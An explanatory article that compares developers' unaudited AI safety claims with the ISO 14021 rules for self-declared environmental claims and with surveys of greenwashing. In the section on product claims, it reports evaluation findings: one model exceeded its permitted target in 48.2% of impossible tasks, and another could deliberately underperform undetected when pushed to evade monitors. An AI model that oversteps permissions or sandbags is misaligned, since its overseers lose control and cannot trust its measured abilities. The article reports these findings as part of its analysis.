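# Unaudited AI safety claims and the ISO 14021 standard for self-declared environmental claims

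## Self-declared claims in environmental labelling and in AI

A self-declared claim is a statement that a company makes in favour of its own product without certification from an independent body. When a manufacturer prints "recyclable" on a carton, for example, the shopper takes the word on trust. Developers of artificial intelligence make similar claims about safety. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, called the model "our most aligned model". An aligned model is one that behaves as its developers and users intend. *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, an article in Fast Company Middle East, puts the claim more plainly, saying that the company calls Astra its safest model to date.

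Perhaps nobody has checked the claim on the carton. Lee and Uehara (2003) observed in *Best Practices of ISO 14021* that self-declared environmental claims often go unverified. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI itself checked the claim about Astra, together with unnamed outside testers.

Environmental claims have a longer history than AI safety claims. Demand for environmental information about consumer products has grown since the late 1970s, according to Competition Bureau Canada's *Environmental claims* (2008). In 1993 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, set up a committee to write common rules for labels. One result was ISO 14021, a voluntary standard for self-declared environmental claims, which ISO first published in 1999 and last revised in June 2026. Lee and Uehara present it as an alternative to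 regulation, because governments would have less need to police unverified claims by law if companies chose to follow the standard.

ISO's *Environmental labels and declarations* (2016), the edition of ISO 14021 in force until this year's revision, defines a self-declared environmental claim as one made without independent third-party certification by someone likely to benefit from it, such as a manufacturer, importer or retailer. Such a claim may still be true, and ISO requires claimants to verify their claims, though they may do so themselves. The claimant holds the evidence for the claim and gains if people believe it. A developer that announces the safety of its own model is in the same position.

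### Who does the checking

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), classifies checks by the interest of whoever carries them out. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the product, or from someone on its side, such as a designer, an investor or an advertiser. A paper mill that weighs the waste paper going into its own pulp is doing a first-party check. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a stationery chain that tests the mill's paper before stocking it. Checks by consumer groups and by regulators who enforce consumer-protection law are also second-party, because they act for the users. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

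The same three kinds of checking exist in AI. A developer's own staff do first-party checking when they attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. A bank that tries out a model before giving it to employees does second-party checking, and a research institute that neither builds nor buys the model could do third-party checking. Certification always means a third-party check. ISO does not certify companies itself, and it explains on its website that a company that wants a certificate has to find an outside certification body.

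ISO and IEC count an outside consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. OpenAI bases its claim that its model Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) partly on "internal and external" testing. Whether the external testing was third-party work depends on who controlled it. If OpenAI chose the tests, decided what the testers could see and had the last word on publication, the external testers were doing first-party work.

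ISO and IEC define independence narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. An auditor who takes no orders from a developer but hopes to win its next contract is independent but may not be impartial.

### Three types of environmental label

ISO has long sorted environmental statements about products into three types, which differ in the information they give buyers and in who vouches for them.

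A Type I label is an ecolabel, such as Germany's Blue Angel. An outside body writes criteria for a category of product, covering several kinds of environmental effect across the product's life, and awards the label to products that meet them. The criteria can be relative, as in Competition Bureau Canada's example of "best 20% in class". GIZ (2025), the German development agency, advises that buyers can accept a Type I label as proof that a product meets specified environmental standards. The absence of a label proves much less, since ecolabel schemes do not assess every product on the market and an equally good one may never have been tested.

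Type II is the self-declared claim, such as "contains 20% recycled material". The company writes it, decides that it is true and prints it. These claims usually concern a single attribute, so a claim about a bottle's recycled content doesn't cover the energy used to make the bottle. A self-declared claim can also appear on a package that carries an ecolabel, and a shopper may not notice that an outside body vouched only for the ecolabel.

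Type III is the environmental product declaration, a sheet of figures from a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. A declaration for cement might give the greenhouse gases released per tonne, among many other quantities. It presents these data without rating the product. EPD-Norge (2022), the Norwegian body for such declarations, presents this as an advantage because buyers can compare products for themselves. Competition Bureau Canada likens the declarations to nutrition labels on food but is less sure of the benefit, because consumers may not be able to weigh the risks that the figures describe. Outside bodies can verify the figures, and ANSI's *ISO 14021:2026, Self-declared Environmental Claims* describes an American programme that accredits organisations to do so.

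*Environmental statements and programmes for products* (ISO, 2022), the general standard above ISO 14021, deprecates the three numbered names in favour of "ecolabel", "self-declared environmental claim" and "environmental product declaration". It also lists a further type for footprints, such as a product's carbon footprint. People in the field still use the old names. For example, ANSI, the American member of ISO, uses "Type II" to explain the 2026 edition of ISO 14021.

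### Greenwashing and safetywashing

Greenwashing means making a product or company look better for the environment than the evidence supports. In the introduction to the current edition of ISO 14021, *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026), ISO uses the word for vague, unreliable and deceptive claims that give a seller an unfair advantage over competitors.

Safetywashing means making an AI model or its developer look safer than the evidence supports. The term reached a wider public through internet forums. Scholl (2022) proposed it by analogy with greenwashing in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, and a similar post followed on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. Scholl did not strictly coin the term, as one commenter remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

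Scholl argued that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would gain by presenting their projects as helpful to it, whether or not they were. His example was a start-up that planned to train a model to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". He thought the project was more likely to do harm, but admitted that he knew only what was on the company's website, which is usual for outsiders judging a self-declared claim.

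Scholl's environmental examples show that greenwashing need not involve a lie, or even a harmful product. Hotels put up signs asking guests to reuse their towels, which lowers the laundry bill. He guessed that the signs do a little good on balance and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. This is a reason to define both words by the evidence rather than by motive. An exaggerated claim misleads the buyer just as much when the seller sincerely believes it, and outsiders can examine evidence far more easily than sincerity.

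In the comments under the post, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, pointed to a questionnaire that he wanted researchers to attach to any paper claiming to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, so that they would have to explain their reasoning. Another commenter compared it to the safety forms that psychology students fill in before running an experiment, mostly as a formality, and feared it would lead to more safetywashing, since people with nothing to say about safety would now have to say something. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a specific written claim at least gives critics something to attack. ISO 14021 is based on a similar hope, that people will make fewer bad claims if they have to make them specific and keep evidence for them.

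### What AI developers claim, and where

AI safety claims come in three kinds, and each calls for a different sort of check.

Some AI safety claims are about the product. "The model refuses requests for help with weapons" is a product claim, and so is OpenAI's statement that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. OpenAI also gave each model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI found that Sol did so in 48.2% of cases, with its production safeguards off, and Astra in none. Anyone with access to both models and the test could in principle repeat it.

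Other claims are about process, meaning what the developer did before release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and pressure-testing its safeguards. A user can learn very little about this from the model itself. To confirm it, someone would need to see the developer's records or to have witnessed the testing. A process claim like this one can also be true of an unsafe model, because it describes the effort but leaves out what the testers found.

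The remaining kind is the promise, for example "we will not deploy a model above this level of risk". ISO and IEC use "verification" for confirming claims about things that have already happened, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. When a developer makes a promise, an auditor can therefore at most judge it plausible, and can verify it only after the developer has kept or broken it.

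Even then, an outsider sees only part of what is needed. Several developers held back models in 2026 over safety concerns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had called its Mythos model too dangerous for the general public. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that by May the company was planning to release models of similar ability to all customers, citing "swift progress" on safeguards. In September OpenAI held back a successor to Astra that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. The companies lost sales through these decisions, at least for a while, which is some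 evidence that their safety promises affect what they do. But the public can see only whether a model is on sale, and has to rely on the developer's own account of what the safety bar was and how far the model fell short of it or exceeded it.

Developers publish these claims in several places. The launch post announces a new model and carries the slogans. The system card, which some developers call a model card, is a longer report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI takes this to mean that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit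 them without a person guiding each step. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reports that this led to additional safety measures before launch. The same company writes both the framework, which contains its promises, and the system card, which contains much of the evidence on whether it kept them. Developers also make safety claims in advertising, interviews and testimony to legislatures, usually with less detail.

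A system card resembles an environmental product declaration in its many pages of measurements, but it is checked more like a "recyclable" label, since the developer selects the tests and reports the scores. It does contain more unfavourable findings than a packaging label would. OpenAI disclosed in its overview of the system card that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests where researchers pushed it to evade its monitors.

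AI safety claims do not fall under ISO 14021, which covers only environmental claims. ISO (2026) also limits the standard to claims about products, which in ISO's usage include services, so an environmental claim about a model sold by subscription would qualify. A claim about how a company made the product can also qualify, but a company's promise about its own future conduct has no obvious place in the standard. The comparison with environmental labelling is therefore closest for claims about what a model does and loosest for the promises in safety frameworks.

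The comparison is still worth making because sellers have described their own products as green for decades, and regulators and researchers have had time to check many of those claims. Safety claims about AI models have a shorter record. Can the record of unaudited environmental claims be used to predict how developers will misuse unaudited safety claims?

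## What ISO 14021 requires of a claim that nobody audits

Companies have had detailed international rules for self-declared environmental claims since 1999, but nobody has to follow them. The claims made since then therefore show what sellers do when such rules are voluntary. Clause 5 of ISO 14021 sets the rules on wording for every self-declared environmental claim, and clause 6 sets the rules on evidence. ISO has replaced the 2016 edition with the 2026 one, but companies worked under the 2016 clauses for ten years, and most of those clauses date back to 1999.

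### Words that a company may not use

Clause 5.3 bans vague claims outright. A company may not call its product "green", "environmentally friendly" or "non-polluting", or use any other phrase that broadly implies that the product benefits the environment or does it no harm. ISO notes that its list of such phrases is only illustrative.

The ban applies however much evidence the company holds, because evidence can't show that a dishwasher is green until somebody decides which of its effects matter, and the word "green" doesn't specify which. Competition Bureau Canada suggests saying instead that a product "uses 20% less electricity in normal use than our previous model". With that wording, a buyer or rival manufacturer knows what to measure.

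Competition Bureau Canada's 2008 guide to the standard was more lenient than ISO. It allowed a vague claim if the company put a supporting statement next to it, and advised companies to use words like "green" only for products whose whole life cycle they had thoroughly examined. Most companies could find a supporting statement for most products, so the exception considerably weakens the ban on vague claims.

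Under clause 5.5, a company may not claim to have achieved sustainability because, ISO explains, there is no definitive way to measure it or confirm that anyone has achieved it. The same reasoning would rule out claims to any other property that nobody can yet measure, perhaps including the overall safety of an AI model. Narrower claims are still possible. For example, Competition Bureau Canada discourages "This wood is sustainable" but accepts a statement that the wood comes from a forest certified to a named forest management standard, because a buyer can look up the certificate.

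A claim that a product is "free" of some substance is easier to test. Clause 5.4 permits it if the product contains no more of the substance than a trace contaminant or background level. Competition Bureau Canada reads this as covering traces of a substance that is everywhere in the environment, but not traces that the manufacturer added. The substance must also be one that such products once contained or still do. Lee and Uehara give the example of a detergent advertised as free of heavy metals. Detergents have never contained them, so the claim is true of every brand, but a shopper would reasonably suspect that the brands that don't make it contain heavy metals.

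### Accurate claims that could still mislead

Clause 5.7 contains eighteen requirements, lettered a to r. A claim must be accurate, and the company must have substantiated and verified it. Many of the remaining requirements cover accurate claims that could still mislead buyers.

The broadest of these requirements, 5.7 k, forbids a company from making a literally true claim if buyers are likely to misinterpret it or if it misleads them by leaving out relevant facts. Competition Bureau Canada gives the example of a product labelled "Free of HCFCs", which are gases that damage the ozone layer. The label is correct, but it would mislead someone who bought the product to protect the air, because the product instead contains volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog.

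Under clause 5.6, a company may leave a claim unexplained only if it holds in all foreseeable circumstances without qualification. Competition Bureau Canada expects few claims to meet this condition, so most will need an explanatory statement. The statement must be reasonably large and near the claim. An asterisk on the front of a carton that refers shoppers to the back isn't enough, but on very small packages the Bureau accepts a telephone number or web page instead.

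Under requirement 5.7 h, a company must consider a product's whole life cycle before making a claim, in case reducing one environmental effect has increased another. Competition Bureau Canada gives the example of a cooling gas that spares the ozone layer but can make a refrigerator less energy-efficient. A manufacturer that advertises the gas must either verify that it benefits the environment overall or state the loss of efficiency.

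ISO doesn't require a full life-cycle assessment for this. Lee and Uehara suggest a table that sets the stages of a product's life against kinds of environmental effect, with a rating of one to three plus signs in each cell. The company fills in the table before and after it changes the product. Suppose the change saves resources in manufacturing and distribution, raising both cells from two plus signs to three. If the new process also needs more toxic chemicals, other cells may drop from two to one, and the company can see that it has moved part of the burden elsewhere. This method takes little work and probably catches the worst oversights, but the company assigns its own ratings, and the table doesn't show how to weigh a saving of ore against an increase in smog.

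A company must also make clear whether its claim covers the product, a component or the packaging. If a cereal box says "recycled package", the claim must be true of both the cardboard and the wax-paper bag inside. The company may not describe one improvement in several ways to make it sound like several. Competition Bureau Canada objects to a label that claims 65% recycled content, then saved trees, then cleaner air, because all three describe the same improvement.

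A claim must also be relevant to the area where the environmental effect occurs. An exporter who prints "recyclable" on a product breaks this rule if the importing country has no plant to recycle it, even if the claim was correct at home. The standard requires a "reasonable proportion" of buyers to have access to a recycling facility, but Lee and Uehara found no figure for that proportion and conclude that the claimant must decide. Competition Bureau Canada set a threshold for its own country, accepting an unqualified "recyclable" if at least half the population has access.

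Claims can also become misleading with age. In Lee and Uehara's example, a company that has used 50% recycled paper in its boxes since 1990 may say so, but it may not add "New package!", which would imply that the change was recent. Under 5.7 q, companies must reassess and update their claims when technology or competing products change. "Uses less energy than other brands" can become false even if the product stays the same. Lee and Uehara say that ISO doesn't define when a claim becomes obsolete, and they expected this to cause problems.

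### Borrowed credibility

Shoppers who can't check a claim may look for signs that someone else has. Clause 5.7 i of ISO 14021 therefore requires that a claim not imply endorsement or certification by an independent body when there is none. Competition Bureau Canada mentions environmental groups that endorse companies in exchange for donations. A company can legitimately put such a group's logo on its package, but the logo is evidence only of the donation, and the company must not place it where shoppers could take it as support for an environmental claim.

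Clause 5.8.4 applies the same idea to management systems, the procedures a company uses to track its effects on the environment. An outside body can certify that a company meets ISO 14001, the standard for these systems. The certificate confirms that the system is in place, but a factory with an excellent system can still make a polluting product. ISO forbids companies to use a management-system symbol in a way that people could mistake for a claim about the product. Lee and Uehara read this strictly and would not allow the ISO 14001 logo next to any environmental claim. They also reject the argument that a product is good for the environment because it comes from a certified factory.

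This rule is sensible because a management system certificate is hard to get and involves an independent check. A buyer has good reason to trust the certificate and may not notice that the auditor never examined the product.

### How a company verifies its own claim

ISO defines verification as confirming that a claim is valid, using reliable data and criteria and procedures set in advance. The definition doesn't specify who must do this. Under clause 6.1, the claimant is responsible for evaluating the claim and providing the data needed to verify it. Competition Bureau Canada reproduces much of the 1999 wording of clause 6. That wording is a good guide to the 2016 text because ISO called the 2016 edition a minor revision and kept the same headings.

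In Lee and Uehara's account, the company chooses a test method, runs the test and collects the data. The company, or someone acting for it, then checks the data before the product goes on sale with the claim on it. If somebody challenges the claim, the evaluation and the check start again.

Clause 6.4 of ISO 14021 limits which test methods a company can use. It prefers international standards, then other recognised standards with international acceptability, which may be regional or national, and then peer-reviewed industry methods. A company may devise its own method only if none of these exists, and it must make that method available for peer review. These limits matter because a company can easily design a test that its own product will pass.

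An accepted test can also be the wrong one for the claim. Lee and Uehara imagine a manufacturer that prints "biodegradable" on its rubbish bags and has data showing that they break down in soil with enough oxygen and moisture. But rubbish bags generally go to an incinerator or a landfill with hardly any oxygen, so the data don't show what will happen to them. Competition Bureau Canada says that a claim should hold in normal use as well as in the laboratory.

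The company also has to keep a file of evidence, with the minimum contents set out in clause 6.5.3:

- the standard or method used, and the test results where verification depends on them;
- the name and address of any independent tester;
- documents to support a claim that nobody could verify by testing the finished product;
- evidence that the company considered trade-offs over the life cycle and the place where the effects occur;
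- for a comparison with other products, the method, the results for those products and any assumptions;
- evidence that the claim will stay accurate while the product is on the market and for a reasonable time afterwards.

The documents in the third item are for claims about how a company makes its product. A laboratory can't find out how much water a factory used by analysing a tin of its paint. The documents are the only evidence for claims of this sort, so Lee and Uehara say that the company needs to have them and must produce them on request.

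### Comparisons

Competition Bureau Canada says comparative claims have the greatest potential to mislead. A company may compare its product or process with its own earlier one or with another company's. The products must serve similar functions and be currently or recently sold in the same market, and the company must base the comparison on a published standard or a recognised test.

A comparison of life cycles must also use the same units and the same "functional unit", a fixed amount of the job that the product does, for both sides. Lee and Uehara compare a glass bottle with an aluminium can, using 300 millilitres of drink held as the functional unit. The bottle needs 75 grams of glass and the can needs 5 grams of aluminium. Fixing the volume makes the weights comparable, but they don't show which container is better for the environment, because making a gram of aluminium has different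 effects from making a gram of glass.

Even a fair comparison allows a choice of arithmetic. Suppose, as Lee and Uehara do, that a company raises the recycled content of its packaging from 5% to 20%. It could calculate the improvement in two ways:

- absolute difference: 20% − 5% = 15%
- relative difference: (20 − 5) ÷ 5 × 100 = 300%

Both results are correct, but Clause 6.3.3 requires the company to state the absolute difference when the quantity is already a percentage. It can therefore say "15% more recycled material" but can't claim a 300% increase. The larger number mainly reflects how little recycled material there was to begin with. A company that went from 1% to 4% could also claim a 300% increase, though its packaging would still be 96% new material.

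"15% more" can also mislead, because a reader could take it to mean 15% more than the original 5%, which would bring the content to only 5.75%. ISO recognised this risk and, in the clause that Competition Bureau Canada reproduces, tells companies to make clear that they mean an absolute difference. "Up from 5% to 20%" would avoid the problem.

For quantities measured in ordinary units, such as seconds or months, the company should instead state the change as a percentage. Lee and Uehara describe a refrigerator that once took 120 seconds to take apart and now takes 60. The company should advertise a 50% reduction, because "60 seconds faster" means little to someone who doesn't know the original time. If one of the two values is zero, the company uses the absolute difference.

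Since the rule depends on the unit, a company that could report an improvement in either form might pick the one that gives the bigger number. If a 100-gram carton goes from 5 grams of recycled paper to 20, the increase measured in grams is 300%. ISO rules this out for recycled content by defining it as a proportion of the product's mass, but claimants can still choose the unit for quantities ISO has not defined.

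### Claims that rest on confidential evidence

Clause 6.5.1 does more than any other rule to make up for the missing auditor. It allows a company to make a claim only if someone can verify it without seeing confidential business information. As Lee and Uehara explain, a company unwilling to show its evidence to outsiders, including the public and its competitors, must not make the claim.

ISO 14021 can rule out a claim even if it is true. Suppose a paint manufacturer cuts its water use from 60 tonnes per tonne of paint to 30 and wants to keep the process secret. If only its production records can confirm the saving and it won't release them, it can't claim the saving. A refrigerator manufacturer can make a claim about electricity use and still keep its design secret, because anyone can attach a meter to the refrigerator.

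This strictness is justified because nobody inspects a self-declared claim on the buyer's behalf. If the evidence is also secret, the buyer has only the seller's word. Publishing the evidence lets anyone who doubts the claim check it, and a competitor may have both the expertise and the motive to do so. The rule would be very demanding for AI developers, who keep much of their safety evidence private. Its drawback is that it prevents companies from making some true claims. A company has less reason to make an improvement that depends on a trade secret if it can't advertise the result.

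Competition Bureau Canada's guide reproduces the rule, including the ban on claims that depend on confidential information, but then says such claims need a third-party audit to confirm that the data support them. A later note adds that confidentiality doesn't prevent a business from making any type of environmental claim, as long as the business can substantiate it and someone can verify it. The Bureau describes this position as consistent with ISO 14021, but that is hard to reconcile with the standard's ban on these claims.

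The Canadian reading has some merit as a policy, though. An auditor bound to secrecy could confirm the saving from the paint manufacturer's records without revealing the process. Few shoppers could understand those records, so one competent auditor might serve them better than a right to see the evidence themselves.

The guide is inconsistent about the audit. In an earlier section, Competition Bureau Canada asks only that the company show confidential evidence to regulators on request and consider giving third parties access. A company that followed this passage could publish a claim before anyone outside the company had seen the evidence, and no outsider would see it later unless a regulator asked. ISO's rule does not have this gap. The Bureau archived the guide in November 2021 and warned that it may not reflect current policy.

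### The edition of June 2026

ISO published the third edition of ISO 14021 on 24 June 2026. The most prominent of the main changes listed in that edition is that every self-declared claim must now belong to a documented "programme".

In the final draft of March 2026, ISO explains that the "programme" behind a self-declared claim consists of the information and records that support it, and that the claimant typically sets it up and runs it. A company can therefore meet the requirement by keeping an orderly file of its own. This is still useful, because a company that has to write down its rules and procedures will find it harder to invent a justification after somebody complains. But a company that advertised its "environmental claims programme" could easily give the impression of more supervision than it has, because the word suggests an outside scheme with members and inspectors, like those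 that award ecolabels.

ISO has also strengthened the requirements for records showing that a claim is valid, and added a duty to disclose the effect of "attribution" where it makes a claim less reliable. Attribution can arise when a factory mixes recycled and new plastic, then assigns the recycled share to particular products on paper. ISO acknowledges in the final draft that, under some of these accounting methods, nobody can guarantee the claimed recycled content in any individual product. The disclosure is useful because someone buying a bottle labelled "50% recycled plastic" might not expect this.

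Clause 5 of the new edition also identifies claims about footprints, "carbon neutral" and "net zero", low-carbon energy, sustainability and circularity as unsuitable for self-declaration, and refers companies to other standards for them. The 2016 edition had a section on how to make a "carbon neutral" claim. ISO had previously kept companies from claiming sustainability because nobody could measure it, but a company can calculate a carbon footprint with enough data and many assumptions. By moving footprints out of the standard, ISO seems to concede that some claims are too complicated for a seller to make based only on its own checks, even when a method exists. Meanwhile, the list of common claims with detailed rules has grown from twelve in 1999 to twenty-one, and now includes "repairable" and "bio-based".

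The confidentiality rule probably remains in the revised standard, at least in some form. ISO has kept a clause called "Access to information", now numbered 6.5.3, and its list of main changes doesn't mention relaxing the rule. Neither fact is conclusive, because ISO could have changed the text under the same heading, and the list may omit smaller changes.

In the introduction to the draft it circulated in 2025, ISO wrote, "Third party audits are not required". ISO had removed that sentence by the final draft, and it does not appear in the introduction to the published edition. Its removal doesn't mean that ISO now requires audits. The final draft still defines a self-declared claim as one made outside any third-party programme, and ISO notes there that a programme "can include" requirements for conformity assessment. ISO defines conformity assessment as confirming, with objective evidence,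 that a claim meets the specified requirements, but does not name who must do so. The published edition has a clause on conformity assessment and an annex of methods, but the annex is informative, which means that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

### No inspector and no penalty

ISO 14021 is voluntary, although Lee and Uehara note that some countries refer to standards from this family in their legislation. The 2026 edition is also a European standard, valid in Estonia since 1 September 2026, but its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation. Competition Bureau Canada told businesses they could depart from its guide as long as their claims were not false or misleading, which is a legal question rather than one for ISO.

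Adopting the standard does not subject a company to inspection. If the company announces that its claims comply with ISO 14021, that announcement is itself a self-declared claim.

Without an audit, the remaining check is that someone may challenge the claim. Lee and Uehara think competitors are likely to challenge comparative claims and that the authorities may then investigate, so they advise companies to have their evidence ready. Competitors have less reason to object to a claim that the whole industry makes, and a single shopper has little reason to ask for test results before buying a bottle of detergent. A challenger can only ask the company for its evidence. If the company refuses, it has broken clause 6, but ISO cannot fine it or withdraw the product from sale.

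## How often environmental claims mislead, and whether audits help

Several times since 2007, regulators, consultants and a consumer group have checked samples of environmental claims from shops and websites. Each time they concluded that a large share of the claims could mislead, with figures ranging from about 40% to more than 99%. The figures vary so much mainly because the samples were chosen differently and the tests were different. Two of the figures come from samples weighted towards claims that somebody already thought suspicious.

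### The European Commission's 150 claims

The European Commission funded the most detailed of these checks, *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020). National legal experts examined 150 claims from 15 countries, spending about a day on each. They passed a claim only if it was clear, accurate and backed by evidence that the public could find. Eighty claims (53.3%) failed on at least one of these points and so counted as misleading. Of the 150, 61 were unsubstantiated (about 40%), 54 were unclear and 47 were inaccurate, with 31 failing on every point.

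Some claims were plainly false. A detergent company advertised "100% recycled plastic bottles" while its own website listed the recycled content as 50%. A refrigerator sold as being in "the highest energy class" had an A++ label when the top class was A+++. On a packet of pasta, "certified GMO-free" referred only to the feed of the hens that laid the eggs in the recipe.

But the experts judged 33 of the 80 misleading claims to be accurate. The only fault in 12 of these was unclear wording, and in another 13 it was missing evidence. The experts thought 47 of the 150 claims, or 31%, were inaccurate. Even that figure is uncertain, because they had no technical training in the products and could only say whether something in a claim seemed wrong to them. They were also not always consistent. One expert found "we are working together with nature", in an advertisement for apples, unclear and inaccurate,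 while another found "we think of nature", on milk, clear and accurate.

A bigger problem is how McGuinn and colleagues chose the 150 claims. They wanted instructive cases, so they prioritized claims that other assessors had already marked as misleading, and they preferred claims with no official scheme behind them. Their sample probably contains a higher proportion of misleading claims than the market does. They called their conclusions from it qualitative, and 53.3% is not an estimate for all green claims in Europe.

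Before the legal review, assessors had looked at a random sample of about 2,900 web-shop pages and advertisements for 52 kinds of product. They found an explicit claim, meaning words or a logo, on 35% of them, and a potentially misleading one on 23%. So about two-thirds of the pages with an explicit claim had at least one that the assessor judged potentially misleading. This is higher than 53.3% even though the pages were unfiltered, probably because the test was harsher. Assessors had to count a claim as potentially misleading if they thought it would be only "slightly easy" to verify, and few environmental claims are easy to verify from a web page. The two-thirds is also a share of pages rather than claims, and pages with explicit claims had two on average.

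Quick impressions can also err in the seller's favour. A margarine company advertised that the plants in its product store more carbon dioxide than they emit. The first assessor seems to have accepted this, but the legal expert, who had a day to look into it, did not. McGuinn and colleagues then checked nine claims that the experts had cleared against the Commission's technical rules for measuring a product's environmental footprint, and two looked doubtful. One described a laundry detergent as "manufactured climate-neutrally", which left out every stage of the product's life except manufacturing.

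### The website sweeps of 2021

In January 2021 consumer authorities released the results of two coordinated website searches, known as sweeps. According to the European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021), the Commission and national authorities screened websites broadly, then examined 344 "seemingly dubious" claims more closely. They had reason to believe that 42% of these claims were false or deceptive. They found vague, general wording in 37%, and traders had not given easily accessible evidence for 59%.

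The authorities picked the 344 claims because they looked dubious, so 42% can't be the rate for all green claims. Working out that rate would require the number of claims they screened, which the Commission's announcement doesn't include. Forty-two per cent of 344 is about 144 claims, which would be 14% of the total if the authorities had screened 1,000 claims and about 3% if they had screened 5,000. The screening may also have missed some misleading claims. The Commission nevertheless headed its announcement "half of green claims lack evidence".

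Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and its Dutch counterpart led the other sweep for an international network of consumer authorities. They analysed almost 500 websites and found that four in ten used tactics that could mislead (Lawrence, 2021, *40% of green claims made online could be misleading consumers*). These included unexplained words such as "eco", home-made logos and the omission of facts such as a product's pollution levels. *Around 40% of businesses' online green claims could be misleading* (Energy Live News, 2021) states that the authorities selected the sites at random. If so, the sample was better than the Commission's 344 claims.

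The authorities counted websites, though, and people soon began to quote the result as a share of claims. The CMA did so itself in a later press release, the CMA's *'Green' claims*. The two can be far apart. Suppose that every site makes ten claims and that 5% of all claims are misleading, scattered at random. The share of sites with at least one misleading claim is then:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

So 40% of sites could contain at least one misleading claim even if 95% of all claims were sound. The share of misleading claims could also be much higher than 5% if nearly all the claims on those sites were misleading.

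### Surveys with stricter tests

The highest rates come from TerraChoice, a North American environmental marketing firm. *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"* (2007) recorded 1,753 claims on 1,018 products in six large stores and found at least one "sin" on all but one of the products. *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009) found at least one on over 98% of 2,219 products, and *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010) on over 95% of 5,296.

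In 2007 TerraChoice found false claims, the "sin of fibbing", on only ten products, and they made up less than 1% of all the claims. The most common fault, in 57% of claims, was the "hidden trade-off", such as a paper company advertising recycled content without attention to the water pollution from its mill. Most short claims on a package would fail that test. TerraChoice based its tests partly on ISO 14021, but the standard allows companies to make claims about a single attribute if they have considered the rest of the product's life cycle.

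The definitions also changed from year to year. The share of products with hidden trade-offs fell from 71.3% in 2009 to 27.4% in 2010, and TerraChoice attributed at least part of the fall to a change in how it defined and applied that sin. It welcomed a rise in "sin-free" products, from about 1% in 2007 to almost 4.5% in 2010, as early good news, but the change in definition could also explain some of that rise.

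TerraChoice had an interest in finding misleading claims. In 2007 it advised shoppers to look for products certified by the ecolabels EcoLogo and Green Seal. By 2010 it belonged to UL, a large testing and certification company, and its report ended with a page promoting EcoLogo and UL's own environmental certificates. News & Review's *Behind the label* pointed out that TerraChoice could benefit if more manufacturers sought third-party verification. Its counts may still be right, but its own analysts judged the claims, and stricter judgments strengthened the case for buying a certificate.

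*How green are green claims?*, a newer survey by the British consumer group Which? and the consultancy London Economics, checked product descriptions against the CMA's Green Claims Code, which is guidance on obeying consumer law. It used descriptions collected from shopping sites in June 2024 for 1,000 products with green claims, chosen in proportions that roughly matched consumer spending. The language model GPT-4o graded each description on up to 24 checks taken from the code. It marked 84% of the products as failing at least one check, and 62% as failing checks under two or more of the code's principles. Vague language was again the main fault. Of the 556 products described in general terms such as "sustainable", 88% came with no explanation or evidence.

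The model could spot a contradiction in a description but couldn't tell whether a claim was true. The researchers discarded two further checks because the model had marked them too strictly. Which? therefore concluded only that the failing products were less likely to comply with the code. The law firm Lewis Silkin gave its summary a stronger title, *Which? study finds widespread breaches of CMA's Green Claims Code* (2025), but added in the text that finding out whether the claims are true would take more investigation.

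The surveys all find that vague claims and missing evidence are common, but they agree much less about how many claims are false. TerraChoice found that under 1% were false in 2007. The Commission's experts called 31% of their hand-picked sample inaccurate, but that figure includes many claims too vague to be either true or false.

### Certified and uncertified claims

None of these surveys tested auditing experimentally, and none compared companies that follow ISO 14021 with companies that don't. TerraChoice used the standard to assess claims but did not separate the companies that had adopted it from the rest. Some comparisons between certified and uncertified claims exist, and the fullest is in the random sample of McGuinn and colleagues. The percentages here are shares of all the pages and advertisements assessed.

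| Kind of explicit claim | Had such a claim | Had a potentially misleading one |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary EU scheme, such as the EU Ecolabel | 3% | 0% |
| National or regional public scheme | 1% | 0% |
| Information required by law, such as the EU energy label | 7% | 2% |
| Any other claim | 31% | 21% |

The assessors doubted about two-thirds of the pages in the last row and almost none in the first two. (The zero for EU schemes is rounded, as they flagged a few coffees and paints.) But they judged whether a claim was clear, seemed truthful and looked easy to verify, and nobody tested the products. An official logo does well on those criteria whether or not the product deserves it. The last row also includes the logos of Fairtrade and the Forest Stewardship Council, which have certification behind them, so the table doesn't cleanly separate audited claims from unaudited ones.

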